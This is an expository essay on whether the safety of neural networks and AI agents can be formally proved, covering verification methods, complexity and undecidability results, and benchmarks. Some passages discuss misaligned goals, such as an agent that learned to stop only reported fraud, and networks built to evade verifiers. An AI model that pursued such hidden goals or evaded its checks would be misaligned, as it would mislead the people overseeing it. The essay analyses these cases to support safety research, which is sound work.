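# The limits of formal proof for the alignment of learned systems, and the empirical methods that can stand in for it

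## What it would mean to prove a learned system safe

A learned system is a computer system that runs on parameters found through training, rather than on rules that a person wrote. Neural networks are the main kind. A large one has billions of parameters, and nobody can tell what it will do by reading them. Researchers have therefore asked whether it is possible to prove mathematically that such a system is safe in every situation it will meet. Some think that very capable systems require such a proof, and others think that one is impossible. They disagree partly about the mathematics and in good part about the word "safe", which people use for claims whose proofs would have very different requirements.

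One example can illustrate most of the distinctions. A bank trains a neural network on several years of past transfers, each labelled legitimate or fraudulent, and then lets it approve or refuse new ones. The network receives each request as a list of numbers, such as the amount, the age of the receiving account and the hour, and computes one score for approving and one for refusing. A surrounding program compares the scores and either moves the money or doesn't.

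### The basic terms

A specification is a precise statement of the property to be proved. For the bank, it might be that the network refuses every request for more money than the account holds. Many specifications pair a condition on the input with a condition on the output. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) gives a very simple example, in which a function returns its input unchanged, the input x lies within 0.1 of 1, and the output must be at least 1. The function fails this specification because of counterexamples such as x = 0.99, which is in the permitted range but gives an output below 1.

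Formal verification means proving, by steps that a machine can check, that a mathematical description of a system meets its specification. A verifier for the bank would use the network's equations to prove that it refuses overdrawn requests for all amounts, without trying each one. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2016) lists three inputs that the verifier needs: a model of the system, a model of its environment, and the property to verify. The verifier returns yes or no, usually with a counterexample if the answer is no.

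Wing (2020), in *Trustworthy AI*, writes this as E, M ⊨ P: in environment E, the system M satisfies the property P. For learned systems she proposes D, M ⊨ P, where D stands for assumptions about data, including data the system has not yet seen. The proof assumes that E or D describes the world correctly, and if it doesn't, the system may fail even though the proof is valid.

A verifier is sound if it never certifies a system that lacks the property, and complete if it certifies every system that has it. A verifier that returns "unknown" for every system is sound but useless. An employee might test the bank's network with a thousand fraudulent requests and certify it if it refuses them all. This test is complete, because a network that refuses every fraudulent request will always pass. It is not sound, because a network that passes may still approve a fraudulent request the employee didn't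 try.

Practical tools are often sound but not complete. They compute a region that is guaranteed to contain all the network's outputs but may be too large. If the region extends past the permitted limit, the result doesn't show whether any of the network's actual outputs do. All the methods that *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019) surveys are sound, but only some are complete.

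### Written programs and trained networks

The best-known success of formal verification is seL4, an operating-system kernel (the core program that controls other programs' access to memory and hardware). Its engineers specified what the kernel should do, wrote code to do it, and proved that the code meets the specification. They knew the purpose of each function before they wrote it, and they recorded that purpose in the specification.

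The bank's network has no such history. Training adjusted its parameters until the scores matched the labels, and no document states what any single parameter is for. Wing describes a deep network, in crude terms, as a mass of if-then-else statements that a human would be unlikely to write.

M is still easy to obtain, because the network's parameters are stored exactly in a file. In that respect the network is better defined than many old banking programs. But the bank lacks P. If it could state mathematically what makes a transfer fraudulent, it could program that statement directly, without training a network. Seshia and colleagues raise the same difficulty when they ask how to specify a module that distinguishes humans from other objects in front of a car.

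They suggest writing a specification for the whole system rather than for the learned part. For the car, the specification is that it keeps a minimum distance from any object while moving. For the bank, it might be that no account loses more than £5,000 in a day without a second signature. Such a property is easy to write down, but it doesn't establish whether the network is good at spotting fraud.

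*Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2016) points out that ordinary software is correct relative to a fixed and known model of a machine, whereas AI systems operate in environments their designers only partly know.

### Four claims about the bank's network

"The network is safe" could mean any of the following.

1. **The output claim.** On every request in a stated, bounded set, the scores stay within stated bounds. For example: for any amount between £10,000 and £1 million going to an account less than a day old, whatever the other fields hold within their ranges, the refusal score is at least as high as the approval score.
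2. **The program claim.** The program that contains the network never does a forbidden thing, on any input or any run. For example: it never pays out of a frozen account.
3. **The harm claim.** The system's actions do no harm in the world. No approval sends a customer's savings to a swindler, and no refusal costs somebody a home.
4. **The goal claim.** The system's goals are safe. Whatever it pursues, it would not work against the people it serves, even in situations that nobody tested.

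The output claim is that f(x) ≥ 0 for every request x in the set D, where f(x) is the refusal score minus the approval score. A proof needs the system's exact parameters, the set D and the bound.

A proof of safety also needs the premise that the running network computes the same function as the one on paper. This can fail because computers round numbers, so the order of operations can change the result. In one standard format, with rounding downwards, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ comes to 0, while 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 comes to 1. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built networks in which such differences trigger misbehaviour only in a particular computing environment, and every verifier they tested missed it.

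For the program claim, let B(p, t) mean that program p has done the forbidden thing within t steps. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) defines safety on a given run as "for all t, not B(p, t)". This must hold at every step of a run that may never end. The premises now include the exact meaning of the programming language and the behaviour of the machine underneath. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists its own premises, which include the correctness of about 340 lines of hand-written assembly code, about 1,200 lines of start-up code that the proof does not cover, and hardware that works as described. It adds that "there are no absolute guarantees about the physical world".

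The program claim covers far more situations than the output claim, but it can be easier to prove. The bank can put a few lines of ordinary code between the network and the ledger that block a payment if the account is frozen. The proof then doesn't depend on the network's parameters, because the code blocks the payment whatever the scores are. This works only when a short check can recognise what is forbidden, so it doesn't work for fraud.

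Proving the harm claim requires a definition of harm, a world model (a mathematical description of the environment) and accurate data about the world's present state. A commenter on *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety*, a sceptical post on the forums LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, illustrated how much harder this is than proving a property of the code alone. A programmer can prove that a piece of code never runs two motors in opposite directions. To prove that the code never sends an innocent-looking sequence of requests that triggers an unknown bug in somebody else's database, the programmer would need a specification that includes everybody else's software. The bank's customers would be harder still to model because, unlike programs, they don't behave the same way each time.

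The post uses the lander that brought the Perseverance rover to Mars in 2021 as an example. Engineers used a verification tool to guarantee that the onboard software would not fail because of its own bugs. They had no proof that the landing would succeed, or even that the computer would not short-circuit. *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety* cites an analysis that attributes roughly a fifth of the total risk of failure in Mars missions to software.

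The goal claim needs a different kind of premise: that the system has goals, that "goal" has an exact meaning for a set of parameters, and that somebody can say which goals are safe. A network that turns a request into two scores may have no goals. The claim becomes relevant if the bank gives the job to an agent that plans, writes to customers and moves money by itself. Two such agents might have treated every past transfer identically even though one had learned to stop fraud and the other to stop whatever customers report as fraud. Only the first would try to stop fraud that the victim would never notice.

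The list runs roughly from claims with few premises to claims with many, but proving a later claim does not prove the earlier ones. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, observes that an aligned system may cause harm by accident and a misaligned one may cause none. For example, a bank agent with good goals can cause harm by misreading a request, while good enough checks may prevent an agent with bad goals from ever hurting anybody.

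### Safe, provable and proved

Whether a system is safe, whether its safety is provable, and whether anyone can find the proof are three different questions. Pérez-Acle illustrates the difference with a program, adapted here to the bank. The program searches the even numbers above 2 for one that is not the sum of two primes, and pays out of a frozen account if it finds one. It is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture, that no such number exists, is true.

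Such a number either exists or doesn't, so the program is either safe or unsafe, whether or not anyone knows which. If it is unsafe, a long enough run will show it. If it is safe, a proof may exist, or the accepted axioms of mathematics may be too weak to yield one. If a proof exists, mathematicians have not found it yet. Pérez-Acle ran the program for up to a million steps without incident, but this doesn't settle whether it is safe. He remarks that a proof is quick to check, but the search for one may never end.

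People confuse these questions. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) separates the first two, holding that even if someone could build a safe system, proving it safe would still be impossible. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) comes close to merging them when it says that where no proof of safety exists, malicious AI systems will very likely find the weakness and exploit it. This is a reasonable forecast of what adversaries would do to much of today's software, but the lack of a proof doesn't logically imply a weakness. The Goldbach program, for example, may have neither a proof of safety nor a weakness.

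A limit on general procedures also does not rule out a proof about a single system. Rice's theorem excludes a general method for deciding what arbitrary programs will do, and *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) concludes that no universal procedure can certify safe behaviour infallibly, completely and in feasible time. The bank needs only a proof about one program, which its engineers may write with the proof in mind. Omohundro made this point in reply to the sceptical post, arguing that people need not verify software in general if they design systems to be verifiable. He is plainly right about the few lines that guard the frozen accounts, but his reply has much less force for the network's parameters, which nobody designed to be verifiable.

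### Proof, statistics and reasons to act

If the premises of a deductive proof are true, its conclusion is true in every case it covers. *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don't Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness* (2013), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), quotes MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that if the axioms are consistent, a proof of ten thousand steps is as reliable as one of ten. An argument made of ten thousand merely probable steps would be almost worthless. People do make mistakes in proofs, however. MIRI cites a digital signature scheme from 2007 whose four-page security proof contained an error, and which other researchers broke two years later. Having a machine check the steps removes most of that risk, but it doesn't show whether the premises are true.

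Statistical evidence comes from a sample. If the bank draws 10,000 transfers at random and its staff agree with the network on all of them, the bank has good evidence that the network is rarely wrong on similar transfers. It has no guarantee about any particular transfer, and little evidence about next month, when the fraudsters will have changed their methods. Researchers use the term distribution shift for such a change between the conditions in which a system is trained or tested and those in which it is used.

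The bank may also have practical grounds for using the network. Suppose it caps the network's transfers at £200, can reverse any of them within a day, and knows that its clerks make more mistakes than the network did in tests. It may then be right to switch the network on. The cap and the reversals reduce the loss from an error but don't make one less likely, so they are reasons to use the network but not evidence that its verdicts are correct. Immanuel Kant drew a related distinction between knowing something and having sufficient reason to act on it.

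In practice the three depend on one another. Wing proposes statistical methods for checking D, the assumptions about unseen data that the deduction rests on. The seL4 team likewise leaves its assumptions about the physical world to validation "by other means". So a proof about a deployed system is never better supported than its premises, but it reduces what must be examined from a whole program to a short list of assumptions.

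### Why people want proof, and whether they can have it

One reason to want proof is that rare failures add up at scale, as Großmann points out. A bank that handles fifty million transfers a day and errs once in a million makes fifty errors daily, but a test of 10,000 transfers would most likely show none. Another reason is that people can test only the situations they have thought of, while a proof about all inputs in a set also covers the ones nobody thought of.

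Tegmark and Omohundro mainly stress the value of proof for capable systems. They argue that a system cannot do what is provably impossible, however intelligent it becomes. They also argue that people could accept a proof from a machine they do not trust at all, because checking a proof takes little computation.

The argument works if its premises hold, but a capable adversary will attack the premises. MIRI gives the example of Michael Rabin, who proved in 1979 that breaking his encryption system would be as hard as factoring a large number. Ron Rivest soon noticed that an attacker could break it much more easily by tricking the user into decrypting a chosen message. Rabin's theorem was correct, but it did not cover attackers who could do this.

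Tegmark and Omohundro nonetheless call proof the only path to controllable AI at or beyond human level. They want AI to turn what neural networks have learned into ordinary code that carries its own proof, because they consider the workings of the networks too messy to prove things about directly. Dalrymple (2023) proposed combining scientific world models with mathematical proofs in *Mathematics for Safe AI*, a paper for the British research agency ARIA. This approach has since been developed under the name Guaranteed Safe AI.

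Großmann takes the opposite view. He accepts that narrow, well-specified objectives are achievable under restricted conditions, but denies that anyone can reliably guarantee alignment across open-ended ones. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) takes a middle position, arguing that verification cannot eliminate all risk, but that proving the parts people can define formally, such as access controls and limits on what data may leave a system, would still block many of the ways an AI agent could do damage.

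The two camps' examples conflict less than their slogans do. Tegmark and Omohundro's most convincing cases, such as a computer that nobody can enter without valid credentials, are program claims, while Großmann's doubts concern goals and behaviour in an open world. A commenter under the sceptical post asked Omohundro whether he meant to prove that a system like the human brain would always act safely. Omohundro answered that he was concerned with making infrastructure safe against attacks by AI. The commenter accepted that as a useful supplement to alignment, but objected that an AI with bad goals could act outside the protected infrastructure.

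## What can be proved about a trained network on a bounded set of inputs

Of the four claims about the bank's network, researchers have most often proved the output claim for real networks. They do this by carrying out the network's arithmetic on ranges of numbers instead of single numbers.

### Bounding a very small network

Most of this work concerns networks built from rectified linear units, or ReLUs. A ReLU leaves a positive number unchanged and turns a negative one into 0, so ReLU(3) = 3 and ReLU(−3) = 0. Here is a network with two inputs and two such units:

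y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

Suppose that both inputs lie between 0 and 1, and that the property to prove is that y is at least −0.5.

Interval arithmetic, the simplest method, works out the range of each quantity in turn. The sum x₁ + x₂ lies between 0 and 2, and the difference x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1. After the ReLUs, the sum unit still lies between 0 and 2, and the difference unit lies between 0 and 1. So y lies between 0 − 1 = −1 and 2 − 0 = 2. This range extends below −0.5, so the check fails.

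The property still holds. For y to equal −1, the sum unit must be 0, which requires both inputs to be 0, and the difference unit must be 1, which requires x₁ to be 1. Interval arithmetic allows −1 because it treats the two units as if they had separate inputs.

A better method bounds each unit with straight lines and keeps the inputs in the formula. The sum is never negative, so its ReLU changes nothing. The difference runs from −1 to 1, and over that range its ReLU never rises above the line (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2. Putting this into the equation for y gives

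y ≥ (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 = x₁/2 + 3x₂/2 − 1/2

Since neither input is below 0, y is at least −0.5, which is just enough to prove the property. The same line would not prove that y is at least −0.4.

For that, the verifier has to split the problem into cases by the sign of x₁ − x₂. If x₁ is at least x₂, the difference unit equals x₁ − x₂, and y is 2x₂. If x₁ is smaller than x₂, the difference unit is 0, and y is x₁ + x₂. Neither expression can be negative, so y is at least 0 for every permitted input.

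Practical verifiers alternate between these steps, a method called branch and bound. They compute linear bounds, stop if the bounds settle the question, and otherwise split on the sign of one unit's input and try again in each half. According to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, tightens the bounds by gradient ascent, uses the result of every split in computing them, and runs the calculations on graphics processors.

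### Why the number of cases can explode

A verifier needs to split a unit into "on" and "off" cases only if the unit's input can be either positive or negative. With n such units, there can be up to 2ⁿ cases, which is more than a billion for 30 units and about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300. The verifier rarely has to check them all, because many combinations are impossible and one good bound can prove the property for every case in a branch.

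The number of cases that remain depends partly on how the network is written. Ladner and colleagues describe a benchmark called Relusplitter, which rewrites a network so that it computes exactly the same function but has more units whose sign can vary. This makes the property harder to verify.

Guy Katz and colleagues showed in 2017 that there is probably no way to avoid this for all networks. They introduced Reluplex, a verifier that extends a standard linear programming method to handle ReLUs, and proved that deciding whether a ReLU network can violate a simple property is NP-complete. NP-complete problems are among the hardest of those whose solutions are quick to check, and most computer scientists believe that no fast general method exists for solving them (the conjecture P ≠ NP).

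Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, sets out a proof that starts from a logical puzzle called 3SAT. The puzzle is a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C", and the task is to make each letter true or false so that every clause holds. Write true as 1 and false as 0. The clause "A or B or C" then becomes

1 − ReLU(1 − A − B − C)

which is 0 if all three letters are 0 and 1 otherwise. For "not C", the network uses 1 − C in place of C. Adding up k clauses gives an output that equals k exactly when all of them hold.

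The network's inputs can also take values between 0 and 1, which have no meaning in the puzzle. So for each input r, the network computes an extra output, ReLU(r − 0.5) + ReLU(0.5 − r) − 0.5, which is 0 only if r is 0 or 1. A verifier that can tell whether the clause count can reach k while all the extra outputs are 0 can solve the puzzle, so a fast verifier for all ReLU networks would also be a fast solver for 3SAT.

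Confirming a bad input is easier than proving that none exists, which matters for safety. Anyone given a bad input can confirm it by running the network once. Bollig calls proving that none exists a coNP-complete problem, and nobody knows a general kind of evidence for such problems that is always short and quick to check.

### What the hardness result leaves open

The theorem is about the hardest networks of each size to verify, and it doesn't show that the bank's network is one of them. Großmann, who uses the theorem to argue against certifying alignment, accepts that it does not make every restricted system hard to verify. Bollig notes that the corresponding problem takes only polynomial time if the network is purely linear, with no ReLUs. He also shows that an exact procedure exists for ReLU networks and always finishes, though it may take a long time, whereas no such procedure exists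 for computer programs in general.

Agarwal (2026) concludes more broadly in *No Certificate for Alignment* that no procedure can be sound, complete and fast at once over an open-ended set of inputs. Exact solvers are slow, and bound propagation is incomplete, as the interval calculation above showed.

The part of Agarwal's argument that rests on the theorem of Katz and colleagues is sound. Agarwal also argues that a fast verifier can query only finitely many inputs, so it cannot distinguish two systems that agree on every input it queries. Agarwal's example is a classifier that outputs 1 whenever its input exceeds a threshold. The classifier counts as aligned if the threshold is 0.04 and misaligned if it is 0.06, and the two versions differ only on inputs between those values.

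The second part of the argument is right about testing from outside, but it doesn't limit a verifier that has the parameters, because that verifier can read the threshold directly. The proof about y likewise covered infinitely many inputs without anyone running the network on them.

### Transformers and inputs of any length

The networks discussed so far take a fixed number of inputs. A transformer, the kind of network behind large language models, instead reads a string of symbols and uses attention to carry information from one position to another. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) studies a simplified version with unique hard attention, in which each position takes information only from the position with the highest score. Ordinary language models take a weighted average over many positions.

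Bergsträßer and colleagues study transformers that either accept or reject a string. If accepting stands for doing something forbidden, showing that a transformer accepts no strings would prove that it never does it. They prove that deciding whether a transformer accepts any string is EXPSPACE-complete. In the worst case, an exact method needs memory that grows exponentially with the size of the transformer, and under standard assumptions the time it needs grows doubly exponentially. Deciding whether two transformers accept the same strings is equally hard.

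The difficulty arises because the proof constructs fairly small transformers that accept a string only if it correctly records every step of a very long count. For a transformer whose size is polynomial in n, the shortest accepted string can have at least 2 to the power 2ⁿ symbols. At n = 5 that is over four billion symbols. At n = 9 it is far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, so testing ever longer strings would never reach one that the transformer accepts.

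The result holds even when each number has a fixed number of bits, but it depends on allowing strings of unlimited length. Deployed models have a maximum length, so nobody could enter the astronomically long strings that make the problem so hard. A maximum length also makes the number of possible strings finite, but there are still too many to check one by one. With a vocabulary of 50,000 symbols, there are about 10⁴⁷ strings of length ten.

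It is also unclear whether training would ever produce such a counter. Bergsträßer and colleagues call the evidence mixed and suggest looking for classes of transformer that cannot encode one. They have shown that some restrictions on where attention can look and how it breaks ties put the problem in a lower complexity class. For now, they think practical tools largely cannot verify transformers.

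### What current tools manage

An annual competition, VNN-COMP, compares verification tools on the same tasks, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report 8 teams and 25 benchmarks. The 2026 competition had 13 tools and 30 benchmarks, with 3,618 tasks on 553 networks. The following benchmarks illustrate the range.

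| Benchmark | Parameters in the network | Property |
|---|---|---|
| LSNC-ReLU | 275 | A controller keeps a simulated quadrotor stable |
| safeNLP | about 4,000 | A sentence classifier gives the same label throughout a small region |
| ACAS Xu | about 13,000 | A collision-avoidance network gives suitable turn advice in stated encounters |
| ViT | 68,000 to 76,000 | A small image transformer keeps its label when pixel values change by up to 1/255 |
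| TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | An image classifier keeps its label under small pixel changes |
| VGGNet16 | 138 million | An image classifier keeps its label when one pixel, several or all 150,528 input values change slightly |

Work on ACAS Xu shows how much faster verification has become. ACAS Xu consists of 45 networks with 300 units each, which advise aircraft on turns using five numbers that describe an encounter with another aircraft. When researchers first verified these networks, checking a single property could take anywhere from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. The verification competition now gives each tool 116 seconds per property.

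Parameter counts can be a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. If only one pixel changes, most of a large network's units may keep a fixed sign, so the verifier has few separate cases to check. A much smaller network can be very hard to verify if all its inputs vary widely. The two transformers in the ViT benchmark have only two or three layers and classify about 60% of unaltered images correctly. Their designers made them shallow and narrow, and replaced one of the usual components, because transformers are so difficult to verify.

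The competition gives the best tool on each benchmark a score of 100 however few tasks it solved, so its scores are not success rates. Ladner and colleagues report a run that gives a better indication of how often a tool succeeds. α,β-CROWN had up to 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 tasks on six image classifiers, all trained specially to make their robustness easier to prove. It reached no verdict on 2,994 tasks, or 5%, and on the worst network the figure was 14%.

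Training these classifiers so that their robustness can be proved makes them less accurate. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, one network classifies 83.5% of the images correctly, and the verifier could prove that 66% stay correctly classified when every colour value changes by up to 2/255. For changes of up to 8/255, which people would hardly notice, a network of the same design classifies 57% of the unchanged images correctly, and the verifier could prove that 35% stay correctly classified. Ordinary training gives well over 90% accuracy on the same photographs, but almost no protection against deliberately chosen changes of this kind.

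A verdict also depends on the verifier being free of bugs. The organisers can check a claimed counterexample by running the network on it, but a verdict that a property holds stands unless another tool produces a valid counterexample. To discourage mistakes, they award 10 points for a correct answer and deduct 150 for a wrong one. Two benchmarks exist mainly to catch faulty verifiers. SoundnessBench contains counterexamples hidden where the usual searches don't find them. SAT ReLU converts logical puzzles with known answers into networks, in much the same way as Bollig's proof.

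These checks are becoming more important as people begin to write verifiers with AI. A team from Stony Brook University built vibecheck, the tool that came second, in two months with the AI coding assistant Claude Code. Its ranking suggests that it is good, but nobody has proved it correct.

Even counterexamples can be borderline. In earlier years the organisers allowed a small numerical tolerance, so two tools could in principle give opposite answers and both count as correct. Since 2026, a counterexample has had to violate the original property exactly, on one fixed version of the software, before it can overrule another tool's proof. The organisers say this makes borderline cases repeatable but doesn't settle them, because the reference software rounds numbers too.

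### Guarantees from random noise

For networks too large for branch and bound, researchers can obtain a weaker guarantee without looking at the parameters. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) presents the best-known method, which certifies a new classifier built around the trained network rather than the network itself. The new classifier adds random noise to many copies of an image, runs the network on each copy, and returns the most common label.

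Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise on each pixel value, and suppose that the network says "cat" for a share p of all noisy copies, where p is more than a half. The theorem says that the new classifier will also answer "cat" for every image within a distance

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The distance is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, R is about 1.16.

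The formula works because a small shift of the image shifts its cloud of noisy copies by the same amount, so the old and new clouds largely overlap. This overlap limits how far the share of "cat" answers can fall, whatever the network. R is the distance at which the share could fall to one half in the worst case.

The theorem is proved, but p has to be estimated from a sample. If the network classifies all of 100,000 noisy copies as "cat", then with 99.9% confidence p is above 0.99993 and R is at least 3.8σ. The sampling procedure can therefore give a wrong certificate with a probability of up to one in a thousand, a risk that a sound branch-and-bound proof does not carry.

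On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in a thousand classes, Cohen and colleagues certified that 49% of test images would be classified correctly after any change of size below 0.5. A change of that size could alter one colour value of one pixel by half its range, or all the pixels by a minute amount.

For the bank, such a certificate would show that a small change in a request doesn't reverse the verdict, but not that the network refuses every payment between £10,000 and £1 million to a new account, because that set is much larger than the neighbourhood of any one request. The bank would also have to run the network thousands of times for every transfer.

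### Using an understanding of the network

Branch and bound does not require understanding how a network works. Mechanistic interpretability tries to work out from a network's parameters what algorithm it carries out. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues tested whether such understanding makes proofs shorter. They trained very small transformers, with one layer and one attention head, to pick the largest number in a short list, then proved lower bounds on the models' accuracy over all possible lists.

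If each number can take 64 values, there are about 16.8 million lists of four numbers. Running the transformer on all of them proves its exact accuracy, but the work grows exponentially with the length of the list.

A shorter proof uses the mechanism the researchers found. The attention head gives more weight to larger numbers, and the rest of the transformer copies the number with the most weight into the output. The proof can therefore check separately how much more weight the head gives a larger number than a smaller one, and how reliably the copying works. It assumes the worst case for the remaining numbers in the list, so it has to check far fewer cases than there are lists.

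Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies on 151 transformers trained from different random starting points. They measured a proof's length by the computation needed to check it. Shorter proofs tended to give weaker guarantees because they relied on worst-case assumptions more often. Shortening a proof weakened its guarantee less when the description of the mechanism matched the network more closely, which suggests that the researchers' understanding of the mechanism contributed to the proofs.

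The main obstacle was the error left over when the shortest proofs replaced the network's large tables of weights with simple approximations. The leftover errors have no pattern that a proof could use. Many of them cancel in practice, but a proof must allow for the worst case, in which they all add up. That allowance grows each time one table is multiplied by another. A heuristic estimate could treat the errors as random, but it would not be a proof.

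Two later papers extended the method to other small networks. One of them, *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes* (Yip, Agrawal, Chan and Gross, 2024), studied transformers that perform modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as hours do on a clock. It found that the ReLU units together approximate the area under a curve, with each unit contributing one rectangle, and used this to bound the units' output without checking every combination of inputs.

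Wu, Jaburi, Drori and Gross's *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks* (2024) examines networks that learned to combine rearrangements of five objects. Their proof ran three times faster than checking every input and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. Explanations from earlier papers gave no useful guarantee. However, this problem has only 14,400 inputs, and a language model would need a far larger speedup.

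### Which of the four claims the proofs reach

Branch and bound directly proves the claim about the network's outputs, as long as the set of inputs can be described mathematically. Compact proofs instead show that the network is right on at least a certain share of all inputs, without identifying which ones it gets wrong.

The description of the inputs can be the weak point of a proof. In safeNLP, one network has to recognise when a user is asking whether a chatbot is human. Its designers took each sentence, generated variations with the same meaning, turned them all into lists of 30 numbers, and found the smallest box that contained them. A proof covers every point in the box, including points that match no sentence, but it doesn't cover a new phrasing that falls outside the box.

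Another benchmark models distribution shift with a second network that produces slanted versions of handwritten digits. The proof holds for the images this second network can produce, but it does not establish whether real handwriting slants in the same way.

Some output proofs do support a program claim. The cersyve benchmark covers controllers for simple physical systems, with networks of 1,000 to 4,000 parameters. Verification tools try to prove that every state in a certain region is safe and always leads to another state in the region. If both hold, a system that starts in the region stays safe forever, even though the tools have examined only a single step.

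This reasoning needs an exact description of how the physical system moves. In LSNC-ReLU, that description is a small network trained to imitate a quadrotor, so the proof is about the imitation. It supports a claim about harm from a real quadrotor only if the imitation is close enough and the harm in question is instability.

None of the thirty benchmarks is about a system's goals. The bank's two imagined agents, one that aims to stop fraud and one that aims to stop only reported fraud, would pass the same check on any set of requests where they behave alike. To tell them apart, the bank would have to specify a set of requests on which they differ and state the right decision for each.

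## What undecidability and incompleteness rule out

Given enough time, a verifier can answer any question about a ReLU network's outputs, but no verifier can do this for all computer programs. Several researchers have concluded that no one will ever be able to verify that an advanced AI system is aligned.

### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

The halting problem is to determine whether a given program will stop or run forever on a given input. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this in every case. Suppose an algorithm H could. We could then write a program G that runs H on G's own code, loops forever if H returns "stops", and stops if H returns "runs forever". H is wrong about G either way, so H cannot exist.

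Now suppose the bank has a verifier V. Given any program, V returns "yes" if the program never makes an unapproved transfer and "no" if it eventually makes one. Anyone with V could solve the halting problem as follows.

1. Take any program M and any input w.
2. Write a new program T that runs M on w internally, without touching the ledger. If that run ever finishes, T transfers £100 that nobody has approved.
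3. Give the code of T to V.
4. If V returns "no", M stops on w. If V returns "yes", M runs forever.

This works because T makes its transfer only after M halts, so T is safe exactly when M never halts. Writing T is mechanical and doesn't require knowing anything about M. Since no algorithm solves the halting problem, V cannot exist.

Henry Rice generalised this in 1953. According to Rice's theorem, if some programs have a semantic property and others lack it, no algorithm can decide correctly for every program whether it has the property. A semantic property concerns what a program computes, rather than how its code is written, such as whether it has fewer than a thousand lines. "Never makes an unapproved transfer" is semantic if transfers count as part of the program's output.

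The proof changes only the last part of T. An idle program, which runs forever and does nothing, either has the property or lacks it, and some other program Q must differ from it in this respect. Once M has finished, the new T behaves exactly like Q. If M stops, T has the property exactly when Q does, and if M never stops, T has it exactly when the idle program does. So a verifier for the property would again reveal whether M stops.

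Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem of 1931 sets a related limit on proofs. For any axioms that a computer can list and that prove only true statements about programs, some safe programs cannot be proved safe from those axioms. Otherwise, the bank could run any program on one computer while a second computer generated all possible proofs in turn. Eventually, either the program would make a bad transfer or the second computer would find a proof that it was safe. The bank could therefore decide the safety of every program, which is impossible.

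### The argument that nobody can verify alignment

The argument from Rice's theorem to AI needs three premises:

- Alignment is a semantic property that some systems have and others lack.
- The verifier must handle every possible program.
- The verifier must always return an answer, and the answer must always be right.

If all three premises hold, no verifier for alignment exists. Großmann cites results of this kind to support his claim that alignment is not solvable. Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Impossibility Results in AI*, collect several dozen impossibility theorems, classify those of Rice, Gödel and Gregory Chaitin as limits of deduction, and conclude that such limits "deny 100%-guarantees for security". The reasoning is valid, but a bank that wants to verify one system needs to accept only the premise about alignment, and whether it must accept even that one depends on what "alignment"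 means.

### Alignment as a semantic property

What the bank's program pays out is a semantic property of the program. Whether the program causes harm also depends on where it runs, since the same program may be harmless in one bank and ruinous in another. Harm becomes a semantic property only once someone fixes a description of the environment and treats it as part of the program.

Claims about goals are harder to classify. Two agents that behave identically on every possible input share all their semantic properties. If an agent's goals are just what it would do in every situation, Rice's theorem applies to them. If its goals also depend on why it acts, two agents with identical behaviour could have different goals, and the theorem would not apply. But properties outside the theorem's scope can also be undecidable. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability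 of artificial intelligence alignment*, give the example of whether a system ever reaches a certain internal state, which they call a semantic property, although strictly it concerns how a program runs. It is still undecidable, since T could enter that state after M finishes instead of making a transfer.

Rice's theorem requires that some systems are aligned and others are not, which is easy to satisfy. Agarwal defines alignment by the share of inputs for which a program outputs 1, and meets the requirement with one program that always outputs 1 and another that always outputs 0. However, somebody who believes that no system could ever be aligned cannot appeal to the theorem, because a verifier that always returned "no" would then be right about every program.

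### Systems that are not arbitrary programs

Melo and colleagues point out that an ordinary neural network always halts, because it has a finite number of layers and each takes a fixed amount of computation. If its input has L bits, there are 2ᴸ possible inputs, and a verifier can run the network on each one. Any property of single outputs is therefore decidable if a program can judge whether an output is acceptable. But decidability doesn't make verification practical. If the bank's network receives three 32-bit numbers, there are about 8 × 10²⁸ possible requests, and checking a billion a second would take 2.5 trillion years.

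Agarwal also accepts that deployed language models are not Turing-complete (able to carry out any computation), because they have a fixed context window and limited numerical precision. The undecidability result therefore doesn't apply to them, and only the NP-hardness result does.

Despite the title of the paper by Melo and colleagues, halting is enough to make such questions decidable only if the input also has a maximum size. Suppose a program receives requests numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on without limit. For request n, it runs another program, M, for n steps, makes an unapproved transfer if M has stopped by then, and otherwise refuses. The program handles every request in finite time, yet no algorithm can tell for every M whether some request will trigger the transfer.

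An AI agent may not meet these conditions. Each call to its language model is finite, but the surrounding program may make any number of calls, store notes and run code that the model has written. The computer's memory is still finite, so the whole system has a finite number of possible states. If it runs for more steps than it has states, with no new input and no bad transfer, it must be repeating itself and will never make a bad transfer. But even 1,000 bits of memory, about enough to store a short sentence, have about 10³⁰¹ possible states, which is too many steps to run in practice.

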